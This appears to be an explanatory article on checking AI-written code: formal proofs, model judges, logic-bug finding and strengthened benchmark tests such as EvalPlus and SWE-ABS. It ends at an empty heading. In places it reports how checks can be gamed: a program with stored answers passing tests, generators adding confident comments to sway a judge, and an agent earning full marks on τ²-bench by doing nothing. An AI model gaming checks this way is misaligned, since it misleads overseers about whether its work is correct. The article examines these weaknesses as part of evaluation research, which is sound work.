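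Each fuzz test has an entry point, a short program that passes the fuzzer's inputs to part of a library. EconoTimes' *Anthropic Details Claude's No-Crash Proofs for 239 Fuzz-Test Entry Points* (2026) explains that Anthropic and Theorem stated the expected outcome as a property of the compiled program: for every input under 64 MB, it exits normally, without a crash, a memory-safety error or a failed assertion. The number of such inputs has more than 150 million digits. Claude wrote proofs of this property for 239 entry points in a few weeks, and Rocq's kernel checked them.

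These proofs total about 180 million lines, according to the technology news site OpenNET in *Аnthropic развивает технику для формальной верификации существующего ПО при помощи AI* (2026), so no person could have reviewed them line by line.

While working on the proofs, Claude also found and fixed hundreds of bugs that fuzzing had missed. One was a buffer overflow in libexpat, a library for reading XML files. Such crashes are good evidence that proofs add something to fuzzing. Both methods used the same entry points and the same definition of failure, so the fuzzers had probably never tried the inputs that caused the crash.

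Some of the benefit of a machine-checked proof comes from writing the model and specification. Andrews and Zhang's work on Python led to 418 bug reports, about 55 of them for bugs that let ordinary Python code crash the interpreter or corrupt memory. They explain that a proof requires an exact description of odd cases that the manual barely covers. The Monad developers found a flaw in their design before anyone had implemented it.

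The main limit of the no-crash proofs, as with fuzzing, is that they don't cover wrong results. For the version of zlib in the Linux kernel, Claude also proved that the code follows the published standard for the compressed format.

The proofs also apply only to the chosen entry points, and to a model in which each program runs as a single thread, with a fixed amount of memory, on a RISC-V processor under Linux. Most laptops and phones have other processors, for which a compiler produces different machine code that the proofs don't cover. For some entry points, the library's code had to change before the proof could succeed, so the proof covers the repaired version, not the one people were already using.

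### Verifying Signal's encryption

A proof that a messaging program never crashes wouldn't show that its messages are private, which is harder to prove. *Formal Verification of Signal’s Protocol with Gemini* (Kohli and Chaudhuri, 2026) describes how Google DeepMind's system AlphaProof Code used AI agents to verify the core protections in the encryption software of the messaging service Signal. WhatsApp and Google Messages also use Signal's protocol.

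EconoTimes' *Google DeepMind Uses AlphaProof Code to Verify a Compiled Signal Harness* (2026) reports that the researchers verified the compiled code of a small command-line program for AArch64, a type of processor found in most phones. The program uses libsignal, Signal's own implementation of the protocol, to set up a conversation between two people and exchange messages. The proofs don't cover all of libsignal, and they exclude key generation. Ganglani (2026), in *DeepMind AlphaProof Code*, adds that they don't cover crashes, memory leaks or the Signal app as a whole.

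Within that scope, the agents proved four properties against an attacker with an ordinary computer:

- Outsiders can't read the messages (confidentiality).
- Outsiders can't forge messages (authenticity).
- An attacker who steals current keys can't use them to read earlier messages (forward secrecy).
- The conversation can become secure again after an attacker has stolen keys (post-compromise security).

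These proofs assume that the basic cryptographic operations are as hard to break as cryptographers believe. A separate proof shows that the initial key exchange stays secret from a future attacker with a quantum computer. That proof is *symbolic*, meaning it treats the cryptographic operations as perfect and covers only flaws in how the protocol combines them.

The work took four weeks. EconoTimes reports about 6.5 million lines of Lean proof, while DeepMind's summary gives over three million. The agents flagged roughly 1% of the codebase for people to examine more closely. According to Ganglani, human experts also reviewed every specification before the agents began the proofs.

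To check the specifications, the researchers put two old bugs back into test versions of the program. The agents then proved that each version violated one of the symbolic security theorems. Those theorems therefore rule out at least two real mistakes, though this was a small test using bugs the researchers chose.

Lean's kernel checks the millions of lines of proof, so nobody needs to read them. But the guarantee also relies on about 26,000 lines of security specifications and descriptions of how the processor behaves, and an error in those could make a valid proof misleading.

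### Should benchmarks require proofs?

Amrollahi and colleagues argue that AI coding benchmarks should require proofs as well as tests, because a proof doesn't depend on a sample of inputs. They accept that a specification can be wrong.

One experiment tested how often models could supply a proof. Claude Opus 4.6 and GPT-5.1 wrote small Lean programs for two benchmarks that come with formal specifications. If a program passed the tests, the model had up to 50 attempts to prove it correct and, if those failed, another 50 to prove it wrong.

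| | Passed tests | Proved correct | Proved wrong | Neither |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Verina, Opus 4.6 | 142 | 29 | 0 | 113 |
| Verina, GPT-5.1 | 136 | 35 | 0 | 101 |
| VeriBench, Opus 4.6 | 60 | 1 | 0 | 59 |
| VeriBench, GPT-5.1 | 44 | 1 | 0 | 43 |

Amrollahi and colleagues concede that most of the programs in the last column are probably correct. If nearly all of them are, requiring a proof from Opus 4.6 on Verina would have given a true accept rate of only about 20%. The false accept rate, measured against the specification, would have been close to zero. The table is therefore better evidence that requiring proofs rejects correct programs than that tests are weak. A proof requirement would probably reject far fewer correct programs now, since newer models have proved properties of much larger programs, as the Anthropic and DeepMind projects show.

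Six real bugs from projects used in SWE-bench are better evidence against relying on tests. In each case, the project's tests accepted the faulty code, but Amrollahi and colleagues wrote a Lean specification that the faulty code violates and the repaired code satisfies.

One of the bugs was in SymPy's code for generating derangements, which are rearrangements of a list that leave no element in its original place. The code compared each rearrangement with a sorted copy of the list instead of the list itself. It therefore accepted [1, 0] as a derangement of itself. The specification requires every accepted rearrangement to differ from the original list in every position.

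The six specifications are short, with a median of 28 lines, but they are favourable examples. Amrollahi and colleagues selected them from about twenty attempts and designed each around a known bug. They point out that code rejecting every rearrangement would also satisfy the SymPy specification. A benchmark would need specifications that exclude mistakes nobody has seen yet.

*Formal Verification is Not Verifiable* (Keles, 2026) is optimistic about proofs but doubts that people can easily check what the proofs rely on. A person can understand and reproduce the single failure described in a bug report, but a proof makes a claim about every input, and one mistake in the definitions, the model or the proof checker can undermine it. Both projects proved properties of compiled code, so their proofs don't rely on the compiler being correct. They still rely on a model of the processor and, for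 programs that run under Linux, a model of how Linux behaves.

Keles's comparison between proofs and bug reports is somewhat unfair, because a bug report is a reason to reject a program. Someone who wants to accept a program without a proof usually has passing tests, and working out what those tests leave out can be just as hard. Amrollahi and colleagues argue that a specification is easier to review than a test suite, because it states the intended property in one place, while readers of a test suite have to infer it from examples. They propose that experts review each specification once, when the benchmark is built, so that every later evaluation can reuse it.

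How convincing this is depends mainly on how much people must review. An expert can review the SymPy specification in minutes, so the case for proofs is strong in benchmarks made of small, well-defined functions. The 26,000 trusted lines in the Signal project are much closer to what worries Keles.

Keles is also concerned about the amount of "formally verified software" being produced. Well-known verified systems, such as the compiler CompCert and the operating-system kernel seL4, still had bugs after years of peer review and use by other researchers. Keles guesses that AI has increased the amount of such software perhaps a thousandfold, far more than the few experts in the field can review as carefully.

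Keles therefore wants developers to name the properties they have proved instead of calling a whole program "formally verified". The broad label can already mislead buyers and users. Symbolic Software's *We Found Bugs in Cryspen's Verified Code* (2026) reports five vulnerabilities in cryptographic libraries offered as verified code.

For some software, nobody may be able to write a complete specification. Keles gives user interfaces as an example, because their quality depends on taste and what users want. A proof could still establish that every button responds, but not that the interface is good.

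## What a model judge's verdict shows

A model judge can assess anything a language model can take as input, such as a user interface or an argument in ordinary prose, because nobody has to turn the requirement into tests or a specification first. In *On the Effectiveness of LLM-as-a-judge for Code Generation and Summarization*, Crupi, Tufano and colleagues give two reasons for using a model judge: numerical measures capture only part of an output's quality, and large-scale evaluation by people costs too much.

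Unlike a passed test or an accepted proof, a judge's verdict of "correct" guarantees nothing about the candidate by itself. It shows only that a certain model gave that answer to a certain prompt. The verdict becomes evidence about the candidate once someone has measured the judge's true accept rate (T) and false accept rate (F) on similar candidates.

### What the judge receives and returns

Judges differ in the evidence they receive:

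| The judge receives | How it can reach a verdict | How it can go wrong |
|---|---|---|
| The task and the candidate | It follows the candidate's reasoning, and often solves the task itself to compare | Its own solution may be wrong |
| A reference answer as well | It compares the two answers | A faulty argument can end in the right answer |
| A list of criteria | It assesses the candidate against each one | The list may omit the criterion that matters |
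| Results from running the candidate | It compares what the program did with what the task requires | Nobody may have run the input that exposes the mistake |

*Not All Proofs Are Equal* (Petrov, Dekoninck and colleagues, 2026) combined two checks in one model judge. Models wrote full solutions to 382 competition problems with known answers. The judge, GPT-OSS-120B, first compared the final answer with the known one, then checked that the solution was complete, meaning that every step followed from the problem, an earlier step or a standard fact. The paper compared the judge's verdicts with those of a stronger judge, GPT-5.4, on 200 randomly chosen solutions. The answer comparison alone agreed with GPT-5.4 on 73% of them, the completeness check alone on 88%, and the two together on 91.5%.

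A model judge's simplest output is a verdict. If the judge runs out of space before reaching one, *Variation in Verification* (Zhou, Xu and colleagues, 2025) counts the result as half an acceptance. This works for measuring a judge but not for deciding what to do with a candidate.

Other judges return a score, which becomes a verdict through a *threshold*, the lowest score that counts as acceptance. Suppose a judge scores 100 correct and 100 wrong candidates from 0 to 10, with these invented results:

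| Accept if the score is at least | Correct candidates accepted (T) | Wrong candidates accepted (F) | T/F |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5 | 98% | 40% | 2.5 |
| 7 | 90% | 20% | 4.5 |
| 9 | 60% | 5% | 12 |

A threshold of 9 suits a generator that can make many attempts, since losing 40% of the correct ones matters little. A threshold of 5 may suit a project where a person will read whatever the judge accepts. The chance that a candidate with a score of 9 out of 10 is correct depends on how many correct and wrong candidates get a 9, so someone has to count them rather than assume it is 90%. Kwok, Li and colleagues found that judges became more accurate when they scored on a finer scale, assessed the same candidate repeatedly and considered each criterion separately.

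A judge can also return a preference between two candidates. In one task from *CodeJudgeBench* (2025), the judge sees a programming problem and two tests, and has to pick the one with the right expected output. Comparing can be easier than scoring. When Petrov and colleagues asked a judge which of two proofs needed less computation or was easier to follow, it agreed with people 82.1% and 85.3% of the time, respectively. When it scored each proof separately from 0 to 10, agreement fell to about 66% on both questions. When comparing, however, judges tend to favour whichever candidate comes first (or second), so Petrov and colleagues randomised the order and estimated the size of this tendency.

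The candidate a judge prefers may still be wrong, so a preference is also not enough for acceptance. Petrov and colleagues normally compared only proofs that had passed their correctness check. When they dropped that condition, 18 of the 20 ratings for the five most accurate models fell, and 26 of the 32 for the other eight rose. Some wrong proofs consisted of simple, high-level arguments, which the judge rated as concise and easy to follow.

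### Measuring T and F

Calibrating a judge means running it on candidates already labelled correct or wrong and counting how many of each it accepts. Petrov and colleagues did something close to this with their 200 solutions. GPT-5.4's verdict differed from that of their two-stage judge on 17 of them. The researchers read those 17 and decided that their own judge was right on 4 and GPT-5.4 on 13. Their judge was therefore right on 187 of the 200, or 93.5%, with a 95% confidence interval of roughly 89% to 96%.

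In ten of the 13 errors, the judge wrongly accepted a solution that omitted an important step, though most of these solutions followed an approach that could plausibly have led to a full proof. In the other three, it wrongly rejected a solution. Two of these were rejected for reusing an argument by analogy without spelling out the analogy, and the third answered a problem that contained a confusing mistake. Thirteen errors are too few to establish that this judge errs mainly by wrongly accepting solutions, since the 95% interval for the share of errors that are wrongful acceptances runs from about 50% to 92%.

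An accuracy of 93.5% isn't enough to calculate precision, which also needs T and F. For illustration, suppose that exactly half of the 200 solutions were correct:

| | Accepted | Rejected | Rate | 95% interval |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 100 correct solutions | 97 | 3 | T = 97% | 91.5% to 99.0% |
| 100 wrong solutions | 10 | 90 | F = 10% | 5.5% to 17.4% |

If half of the future candidates are correct too, the judge's precision is 97 out of 107, or 91%. If only one in ten is correct, precision falls to 52%, and the uncertainty about F matters much more. Precision then ranges from 38% to 66% across the interval for F, so a user couldn't tell whether most accepted solutions were right. Narrowing the interval takes many more labelled cases. By the 3/n calculation used for random tests, a judge would have to reject about 300 wrong candidates in a row to show that its F is below 1%.

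The labels can also be wrong. Petrov and colleagues read only the solutions on which the two models disagreed, so an incomplete proof that both models accepted counted as correct. There were therefore at least 13 errors.

Even a carefully measured error rate may not apply to new candidates. Petrov and colleagues also tested OPC-R1-8B, a model that some of them had helped train specifically to check proofs. It agreed with the final labels in only 71.5% of cases, a lower rate than in the original tests. They attribute the drop to harder problems and to stronger generators, whose mistakes are more difficult to find.

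### What a judge can assess

Program P5 from the small task is correct but slow, and the three tests and the proof all accept it. A judge that reads the code can detect how slow it is. On a list of a million numbers, P5 makes about a trillion comparisons and P1 about a million. At a billion comparisons per second, P5 takes around 17 minutes and P1 a thousandth of a second.

Rejecting P5 as incorrect would still be a false reject, but someone who plans to use the program on long lists would want to know about its running time. A judge's designers can make running time a separate criterion, so that the acceptance rule sets how much it counts. Reading the code also exposes P4's stored answers.

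A judge can compare a patch with the original request and detect that it solves a different problem, a fault Lamb often sees in AI-generated contributions to DataFusion. Petrov and colleagues tested a related ability in mathematics. They told models to use a particular technique, then asked a judge whether each correct solution really used it. They estimate the judge's accuracy at 91%, based on 100 cases. In the nine cases the judge got wrong, the model had tried the technique and abandoned it, or had used it only for a minor step.

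Readability is harder to calibrate because people disagree about it. In Petrov and colleagues' study, two people who compared the same proofs agreed 84.8% of the time on which needed less computation and 80.7% on which was easier to follow. The study's model judge agreed with people about as often as they agreed with each other, which is probably close to the highest measurable agreement. Most of these people were the paper's authors, but agreement with an outside annotator was slightly higher on both questions.

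People agreed on which proof was more concise only 58.2% of the time, so their preferences would make poor labels. The researchers instead measured conciseness by having a model shorten each proof as far as possible without changing the argument, then comparing the lengths before and after.

### Harder problems and stronger generators

Zhou and colleagues measured how a judge's errors depend on the problem and the generator. They used 15 models, each as both generator and judge, on 2,347 mathematics problems, 1,196 general knowledge questions and 901 verbal reasoning problems. Every problem had a known answer, which the judges didn't see. For each problem, they gave the judges eight solutions from each model, half of them correct where possible.

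Judges accepted a smaller share of correct solutions when the problems were hard, apparently because they often solve the problem themselves and reject solutions that don't match their own answer. Their answers are more often wrong on hard problems, and 39.1% of the false rejects in the hard set involved such a mistake. The share of wrong solutions that judges accepted had no clear relationship with difficulty.

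How much a model judge's acceptance shows can depend heavily on which model generated the solution. On mathematics problems, the judge Qwen2.5-72B accepted 32% of the wrong solutions from Llama-3.1-8B and 83% of those from the stronger Qwen3-32B. Even if this judge accepted every correct solution, its acceptance would multiply the odds that a solution is correct by about 3.1 for Llama-3.1-8B and only 1.2 for Qwen3-32B.

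Weak generators tend to contradict themselves or make other obvious mistakes. A strong generator may miss a case early and then reason consistently from that mistake, which makes the solution look sound. Iyengar found a similar rise in F for the tests in HumanEval, so the problem isn't limited to judges.

Zhou and colleagues compared GPT-4o with the much smaller Qwen2.5-7B as filters for mathematics solutions, and found that the better judge helped less than one might expect. Neither filter raised accuracy by more than about 10 percentage points for strong generators, or for very easy or very hard problems. Filtering helped weaker generators more. On one group of fairly easy problems, filtering with GPT-4o reduced the gap between a small Gemma model and a larger one from 10.3 points to 2.5.

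These models are now old, so the percentages probably don't describe current judges, but the patterns are more likely to last. Zhou and colleagues found them again with models trained to reason at length and with a larger model of 235 billion parameters, although longer reasoning improved the verdicts.

The evidence for code is similar. *Benchmarking Code Verification Strategies with LLMs-as-a-judge*, from the 2026 ICLR machine-learning conference, found that on harder programming problems, model judges struggle both to predict whether a program is correct and to write tests for it. Combining test-writing with a more direct judgment consistently worked better than either method alone. When judges wrote several tests, the tests were more accurate and varied if written in sequence rather than independently.

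### Irrelevant features of the code

A correct program stays correct if someone renames its variables, rewrites its comments or changes its layout. In *Don't Judge Code by Its Cover*, Moon, Hwang and colleagues (2026) defined six kinds of superficial variation like these and found that they systematically affect judges that assess code without a reference solution.

A judge can be tested without labelled candidates by showing it two versions of a program that behave identically. If it accepts one and rejects the other, one of the verdicts must be wrong. A function that finds the largest number in a list can be tested in a similar way, by reversing the list and checking that the result stays the same. A consistent judge may still be a bad one, since a judge that accepted everything would be consistent.

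Sensitivity to surface features also makes calibration less reliable. Suppose the labelled programs have few comments, but a new generator adds comments confidently claiming that the code handles every edge case. If these comments make the judge more likely to accept a program, its F on the new programs will be higher than the measured F. Removing the comments first would help, but it would also remove evidence about whether the program is easy to read. The problem is worse when a generator learns from the judge's verdicts, because it can learn to produce whatever features make acceptance more likely.

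### Finding bugs that don't crash

Anthropic's *Finding logic bugs without general-purpose bug oracles* (2026) provides the best recent evidence on how well models find subtle faults in real software. A logic bug makes software break an implicit rule about how it should work, often without a crash or other failure that an automatic tool would detect.

The researchers collected 21 logic bugs that developers had already fixed in SQLite, zstd, brotli and image-png, four widely used pieces of software, and tried four ways of finding them again with a model:

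- In *code review*, an AI agent reads the code and looks for faults.
- In an *informal correctness proof*, the model tries to argue that the code is correct, and any step that fails points to a possible bug. No proof checker is involved.
- In *symbolic execution*, a tool runs the program on symbols that stand for unknown inputs and works out which values would lead to a failure.
- In *fuzzing*, the model writes extra checks so that the fuzzer can detect wrong behaviour.

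*Linux, к твоему контролёру есть вопросы* (Antipov, 2026) reports that when the researchers told Claude Mythos 5 which rule the code had broken, it found all 21 bugs with informal proofs, 20 with code review, 13 with symbolic execution and one with fuzzing. Without that information, it found 11 with code review and 8 with informal proofs. The two methods that rely on the model's own reading of the code did best, which is a strong result for judges.

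It also suggests that working out the rule is often harder than checking it. A judge with a good list of criteria may catch faults it would otherwise miss. But some of the improvement could come simply because a rule also shows the model where to look.

Without the rules, code review missed 10 of the 21 bugs. A judge that missed such a bug would accept the faulty program. The sample is small, so the 95% interval for the share of bugs found runs from about 32% to 72%. The bugs came from mature software in which earlier reviewers had overlooked them, so a judge would probably catch more of the ordinary mistakes in new code.

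Faisal (2026) writes in *Claude Found a Seven-Year Bug in the Rust Compiler* that the models also reported 316 bugs outside the set of 21. Of these, 189 were already known or fixed, and Anthropic is reporting the other 127 to developers. Code review also found a flaw in macOS that, according to Antipov, let any local user change who owned system files and so take full control of the computer. Memory protections don't stop this kind of attack, because the program never misuses memory.

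Outside security firms or Anthropic reviewed 1,752 reported security flaws from an earlier collection, all of which Anthropic's models had rated high or critical. According to CyberScoop, the reviewers confirmed over 90% as real flaws and over 62% as high or critical. These figures measure the precision of the models' rejections, but not how many flaws the models missed, so they can't be used to calculate F.

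A rejection can also be easier to confirm than an acceptance. Claude found a five-line program that the Rust compiler accepts as safe but that reads memory after freeing it. Miri, a tool that detects invalid memory use in Rust programs, confirmed the fault, and anyone can repeat that test without trusting Claude. No single run can confirm a judge's conclusion that a program has no faults. Most rejections don't come with such a clear demonstration. Even in this case, Faisal reports that Nicholas Carlini, one of the researchers, asked Rust developers to check the example before he reported it.

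### How far better models help

Some judges already do as well as tests for particular purposes. *Verification Limits Code LLM Training* (2025) used language models to select AI-written programs for training another model, scoring each program on correctness, code quality and common programming practice. Training on the selected programs worked about as well as training on programs chosen by structured test suites, and consistently better than using minimal tests. This comparison measures how useful the programs were for training, so it doesn't show that the judges' T and F verdicts matched those of the tests.

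A judge can be useful even if it is far from perfect. Kwok and colleagues had Gemini 2.5 Flash compare several attempts by Claude Opus 4.6 at tasks in Terminal-Bench, a benchmark of command-line work. The judge picked the better of two attempts 78.9% of the time. Using the judge to help choose among five attempts raised the share of tasks completed from 81.8% to 86.4%, even though Gemini 2.5 Flash was older and cheaper than Claude Opus 4.6.

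Newer judges also make fewer mistakes. In Petrov and colleagues' audit, GPT-5.4 was wrong on 4 of the 17 disputed solutions and the smaller judge on 13. The improvement is larger in Anthropic's comparison. Without being given the rules, Claude Sonnet 4.5 found one of the 21 bugs, Claude Opus 5.5 found 13 and Claude Mythos 5.2 found 15. Antipov notes that newer models have memorized some of the old bugs, which probably accounts for part of the rise. Memorization can't explain how models found bugs that nobody had reported, such as the one in macOS.

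A team can replace its judge with a better model and keep the same prompt and criteria, whereas tests stay the same until someone edits them. This is an advantage for requirements that nobody has formalised. But generators also improve, and Zhou and colleagues' results suggest that the mistakes that better generators still make are harder to recognise. A team that changes either model therefore needs new labelled cases from its current generator before it can rely on the old values of T and F.

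## What happens when one check is made stronger

A team that finds wrong programs among the ones it accepted will usually try to make its check stronger. It might write more tests, raise the score that a model judge has to give, or require a proof where tests used to be enough. These changes affect the accepted candidates in different ways:

- *Adding a condition* can only shrink the accepted set.
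- *Moving a threshold* reduces one kind of error and increases the other.
- *Replacing a check* with one that uses different evidence can reject candidates that the old check accepted and also accept candidates that it rejected.

### Adding a condition

In the small task, adding the test [9, 2] → 9 rejects P3 and P4. P2 stays rejected because it still fails on [5, 3, 7]. Any program that passes the longer list of tests also passes the shorter one, so neither the true accept rate (T) nor the false accept rate (F) can rise. T stays the same if every accepted correct candidate meets the new condition, and falls otherwise. For example, a strict time limit would lower T by rejecting P5.

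Wu and colleagues point out that this holds only for a fixed set of candidates and for tests that always give the same result. If the generator runs again with the new tests, it may produce different candidates. They describe an experiment on small programs in which a larger set of tests reduced the number of correct repairs, because running the tests used up time that the repair system could have spent trying more patches.

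### Moving a threshold

For the judge with invented scores in the previous section, raising the threshold from 7 to 9 lowers F from 20% to 5%, but it also lowers T from 90% to 60%.

Like an extra test, a higher threshold for the judge's score can only remove candidates, but it adds no new evidence. The judge still ranks the candidates in the same order. If a wrong candidate scores 10 and a correct one scores 9, no threshold accepts the correct one and rejects the wrong one, but an extra test might.

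### Replacing a check

Now suppose the team drops the three original tests and requires a proof instead. The proof's specification is that the result is at least as large as every element of the list. Assume someone finds a proof whenever one exists.

P3 returns 2 for [9, 2] and P4 returns 0, so neither program satisfies the specification, and the new check rejects both. But P2, which returns the sum of the absolute values, satisfies the specification on every list, as it did in the property-based tests. The proof checker therefore accepts P2, although the original tests had rejected it on the first input.

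| Program | Three original tests | Proof that no element exceeds the result | Proof that, in addition, the result is in the list |
|---|---|---|---|
| P1 (correct) | Accept | Accept | Accept |
| P2 (sum of absolute values) | Reject | Accept | Reject |
| P3 (last element) | Accept | Reject | Reject |
| P4 (stored answers) | Accept | Reject | Reject |
| P5 (correct but slow) | Accept | Accept | Accept |

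Although the proof covers infinitely many lists and the tests covered only three, each test compared the result with the exact answer, so it could reject a result that was too large. The specification sets only a lower limit, which P1 and P2 both meet. Adding "the result is in the list" to the specification rules out P2, because P2 returns 15 for [5, 3, 7], and 15 is not in that list.

Keeping the three tests alongside the weaker proof would also have removed P2. A team that keeps its old check can be sure that the change only removes candidates, but a team that drops it has to find out what the old check was rejecting. This seems to matter in practice, since many of the verified programs in Vempaty and colleagues' results had specifications weaker than the requirement.

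### Candidates that a check can't tell apart

Every check groups together candidates that give it the same evidence, so accepting one member of a group means accepting all of them. The original tests put P1, P3, P4 and P5 in one group because all four return 7, 2 and 4. P2 returns 15, 3 and 4, so it is in its own group. The weaker specification instead puts P1, P2 and P5 together because all three satisfy it.

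An extra test can split a group. On the input [9, 2], P1 and P5 return 9, P3 returns 2 and P4 returns 0, so the large group splits into three. Moving a threshold changes which groups the check accepts but never splits a group. A replacement check draws new groups and may combine candidates that the old check separated, as it did with P1 and P2.

If a check gives the same result for a group of correct and wrong candidates, no rule that relies on that check alone can separate them. Examining the same evidence more carefully doesn't help.

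In a scientific example from *Veritas*, an AI agent has to write a program that uses ultrasonic signals from twelve sensors to locate damage on a 40 cm square plate, a smaller stand-in for a metre-scale problem. The task comes with a placeholder program that always answers with the centre of the plate. A general-purpose coding agent wrote a check that ran each candidate on recordings of the undamaged plate and confirmed that the answer was a point on the plate. A real method and the placeholder both pass, because an undamaged plate has no damage location to compare the answer with.

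The check from *Veritas* altered the recordings to imitate damage at three known points, each 5.7 cm from the centre, and allowed an error of up to 3 cm. The placeholder failed at the first point, and the reference solution passed at all three. The check was stronger because it used inputs on which a real method and the placeholder give different answers.

Official checks can have the same weakness. *Veritas* audited 146 tasks from τ²-bench, a benchmark in which agents serve simulated customers. In 24 of them, the correct actions leave the database unchanged, so comparing databases can't distinguish an agent that acts correctly from one that does nothing. In 23 of those 24, the official check has no other condition that could distinguish them, so an agent that does nothing earns full marks.

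### When a stricter check raises precision

Suppose a check accepts C correct and W wrong candidates. A stricter version keeps a share c of the correct ones and a share w of the wrong ones. The new precision is

cC / (cC + wW).

The stricter check changes the odds that an accepted candidate is correct from C/W to (c/w) × (C/W). Precision therefore rises only if c is greater than w, meaning that the check keeps a larger share of the correct candidates than of the wrong ones.

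The tests in the worked example accepted 285 correct and 140 wrong candidates. Here are two ways of making them stricter:

| | Correct candidates kept | Wrong candidates kept | Precision |
|---|---|---|---|
| Original tests | 285 | 140 | 67.1% |
| A useful extra condition | 270 (94.7%) | 80 (57.1%) | 77.1% |
| A harmful extra condition | 185 (64.9%) | 120 (85.7%) | 60.7% |

The harmful condition removes 20 wrong candidates but also 100 correct ones. This could happen if the new tests require details specific to one known solution. They would then reject correct patches that use a different design and accept wrong patches that resemble the known solution.

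Equivalently, precision rises if the share of correct candidates among the new rejects is lower than the old precision. The useful condition newly rejects 15 correct and 60 wrong candidates, so 20% of its new rejects are correct, well below the old precision of 67.1%. For the harmful condition, 83% are correct. A team can therefore estimate the effect of a stricter check by reviewing a random sample of its new rejects.

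Wu and colleagues' survey of patch checks shows how much the effect of a stronger check can depend on the candidate patches. PATCH-SIM, an older filter for automatic repairs, assumes that a correct patch has little effect on runs that already passed. In its original evaluation, it rejected 62 of 110 wrong patches and none of 29 correct ones, which raised precision from 21% to 38%. In a later evaluation on patches from a different repair tool, it rejected 210 of 493 wrong patches and 3 of 10 correct ones. Precision rose only from 2.0% to 2.4%, and with ten correct patches, even the direction of that change is uncertain.

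Making a filter more precise may also remove too many correct candidates. Wu and colleagues cite an experiment that counted how often the top-ranked patch from ten repair tools was correct. The count was 176 without a filter, 127 with PATCH-SIM and 185 with a newer filter called PRISM. A filter can raise this count by removing a wrong patch ranked above a correct one, but it lowers the count if it removes the only correct patch for a bug.

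### The enlarged HumanEval tests

*Is Your Code Generated by ChatGPT Really Correct?* (Liu, Xia and colleagues, 2023) is the best-known early study of what happens when a benchmark gets more tests. It used a method called EvalPlus to raise the average number of tests per problem across HumanEval's 164 problems from 9.6 to 764.

ChatGPT first wrote about 30 inputs for each problem. A program then made many small changes to these inputs, such as removing an item from a list or adding 1 to a number. A reference solution produced the expected results. For about half of the problems, the researchers also wrote preconditions, so that the tests wouldn't penalise a program for its behaviour on invalid inputs.

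Scores fell for nearly all of the 26 models. These are the percentages of problems solved in a single attempt:

| Model | Original tests | Enlarged tests |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4 | 88.4 | 76.2 |
| ChatGPT | 73.2 | 63.4 |
| WizardCoder-CodeLlama | 73.2 | 64.6 |
| Phind-CodeLlama | 71.3 | 67.1 |

GPT-4's fall reflects 20 programs that passed the original tests but failed the enlarged ones. A program from ChatGPT shows how wrong code could pass. It was supposed to return the elements that two lists have in common, in sorted order, but after sorting them it converted the result to a set, which doesn't preserve the order. The output happened to be in the right order for the original test inputs.

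Some rankings changed too. On the original tests, ChatGPT tied with WizardCoder-CodeLlama and was ahead of Phind-CodeLlama. On the enlarged tests, it was slightly behind both, solving two fewer problems than WizardCoder-CodeLlama and six fewer than Phind-CodeLlama.

The number of tests turned out to matter less than which tests they were. Liu and colleagues also made smaller sets and compared GPT-4's scores on them:

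| How the tests were chosen | Average tests per problem | GPT-4's score |
|---|---|---|
| Original tests | 9.6 | 88.4 |
| Enough to run the same branches of the code as the full set | 11.3 | 86.0 |
| Enough to reject the same wrong programs from other models | 13.8 | 78.7 |
| Full set | 764 | 76.2 |

About four extra tests per problem caused most of the fall, because each one distinguished real incorrect programs from correct ones. Tests chosen to run more of the code caused much less of it, because running a faulty line doesn't expose the fault unless the input makes the result wrong.

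EvalPlus also changed the oracle. Liu and colleagues found 18 defects in HumanEval's own reference solutions, including 10 with faulty logic. One solution, meant to recognise valid dates, rejected 31 December 1999 because it was missing a pair of brackets, and none of the original tests had exposed the error. Liu and colleagues rewrote the reference solutions because the new tests could otherwise have rejected correct programs.

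### Strengthened SWE-bench tests

Adding tests is harder for SWE-bench, because a patch changes part of a large project and correct patches can differ a lot. *UTBoost* (Yu, Zhu and colleagues, 2025) used GPT-4o to write extra tests. Two of the researchers then reviewed each patch that had passed the official tests but behaved differently from the human fix on the new ones. One problem required a plotting function to handle missing data. The official test covered only data missing from both inputs at once, so a patch that failed when data was missing from just one input had passed.

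The researchers also repaired the software that reads the test logs. When a test's entry ran over two lines, the software could record a comment such as "Regression for #9362" as the test's name. On SWE-bench Verified, the repair exposed 79 wrongly accepted patches, nearly as many as the 92 that the new tests exposed. A check can therefore become stronger without new tests if it reads the existing results correctly. Across Verified and the smaller SWE-bench Lite, the repair and the new tests together exposed 345 wrongly accepted patches.

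Yu and colleagues' later *SWE-ABS* goes much further. GPT-5 first writes tests that run the code affected by the human fix. It then writes incorrect patches that look reasonable and pass the official tests, and adds tests that reject them. If a new test rejects a patch that seems equivalent to the human fix, the system tries to loosen that test.

For example, the fix for one Django problem has to convert a database password to text. The official tests used only passwords that were already text, so 25 patches without the conversion passed. The new tests included passwords that weren't text.

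*SWE-ABS* applied both sets of added tests to the same 11,041 patches, which came from the 30 best agents on the SWE-bench Verified leaderboard at the end of 2025 and had all passed the official tests:

| | UTBoost tests | SWE-ABS tests |
|---|---|---|
| Problems on which the new tests reject at least one patch (of 500) | 10 | 251 |
| Patches rejected | 105 | 2,184 |
| Average fall in an agent's score (percentage points) | 0.70 | 14.56 |
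| Agents whose rank changed (of 30) | 24 | 30 |
| Correlation between old and new ranks | 0.98 | 0.82 |

Under the SWE-ABS tests, the leading agent's score fell from 78.8% to 62.2%, and it dropped from first place to fifth. The second-place agent had fewer patches rejected and moved up to first.

The rank changes are weaker evidence than the fall in scores. The UTBoost tests rejected under 1% of the patches but changed the rank of 24 of the 30 agents, because many agents have nearly the same score. *Coding Agents Have Converged* (2026) compared neighbouring entries at the top of the same leaderboard and couldn't statistically separate any of the 29 pairs. The old order of the top agents was therefore largely uncertain, and the new order may be too.

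Part of that fall could come from new tests that reject correct patches. Yu and colleagues inspected the tests for all 500 problems and found that 53 (10.6%) had new tests that required details of the human fix. They corrected these tests before calculating the results in the table. They call the 10.6% a false-negative rate, but Wu and colleagues note that it counts problems with faulty tests, not correct patches that the tests reject. Leaving out the 53 problems still gives 1,683 rejected patches, or 15% of the total, so those problems don't explain most of the result.

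Yu and colleagues also examined 100 of the rejected patches. They attributed 47 to faulty logic and 35 to incomplete fixes, and found smaller errors in the rest. If nearly all the rejected patches are wrong, the new tests raise precision considerably. But the reviewers named the error in each patch rather than independently judging whether it had one, so this sample probably makes the new tests look better than they are.

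The original tests were no better on SWE-Bench Pro, a harder benchmark on which the best agent solved only 45.9% of the full set of problems. On 150 of those problems, the strengthened tests lowered scores by an average of 16.5 points, slightly more than on SWE-Bench Verified.

### Comparing patches with the human fix

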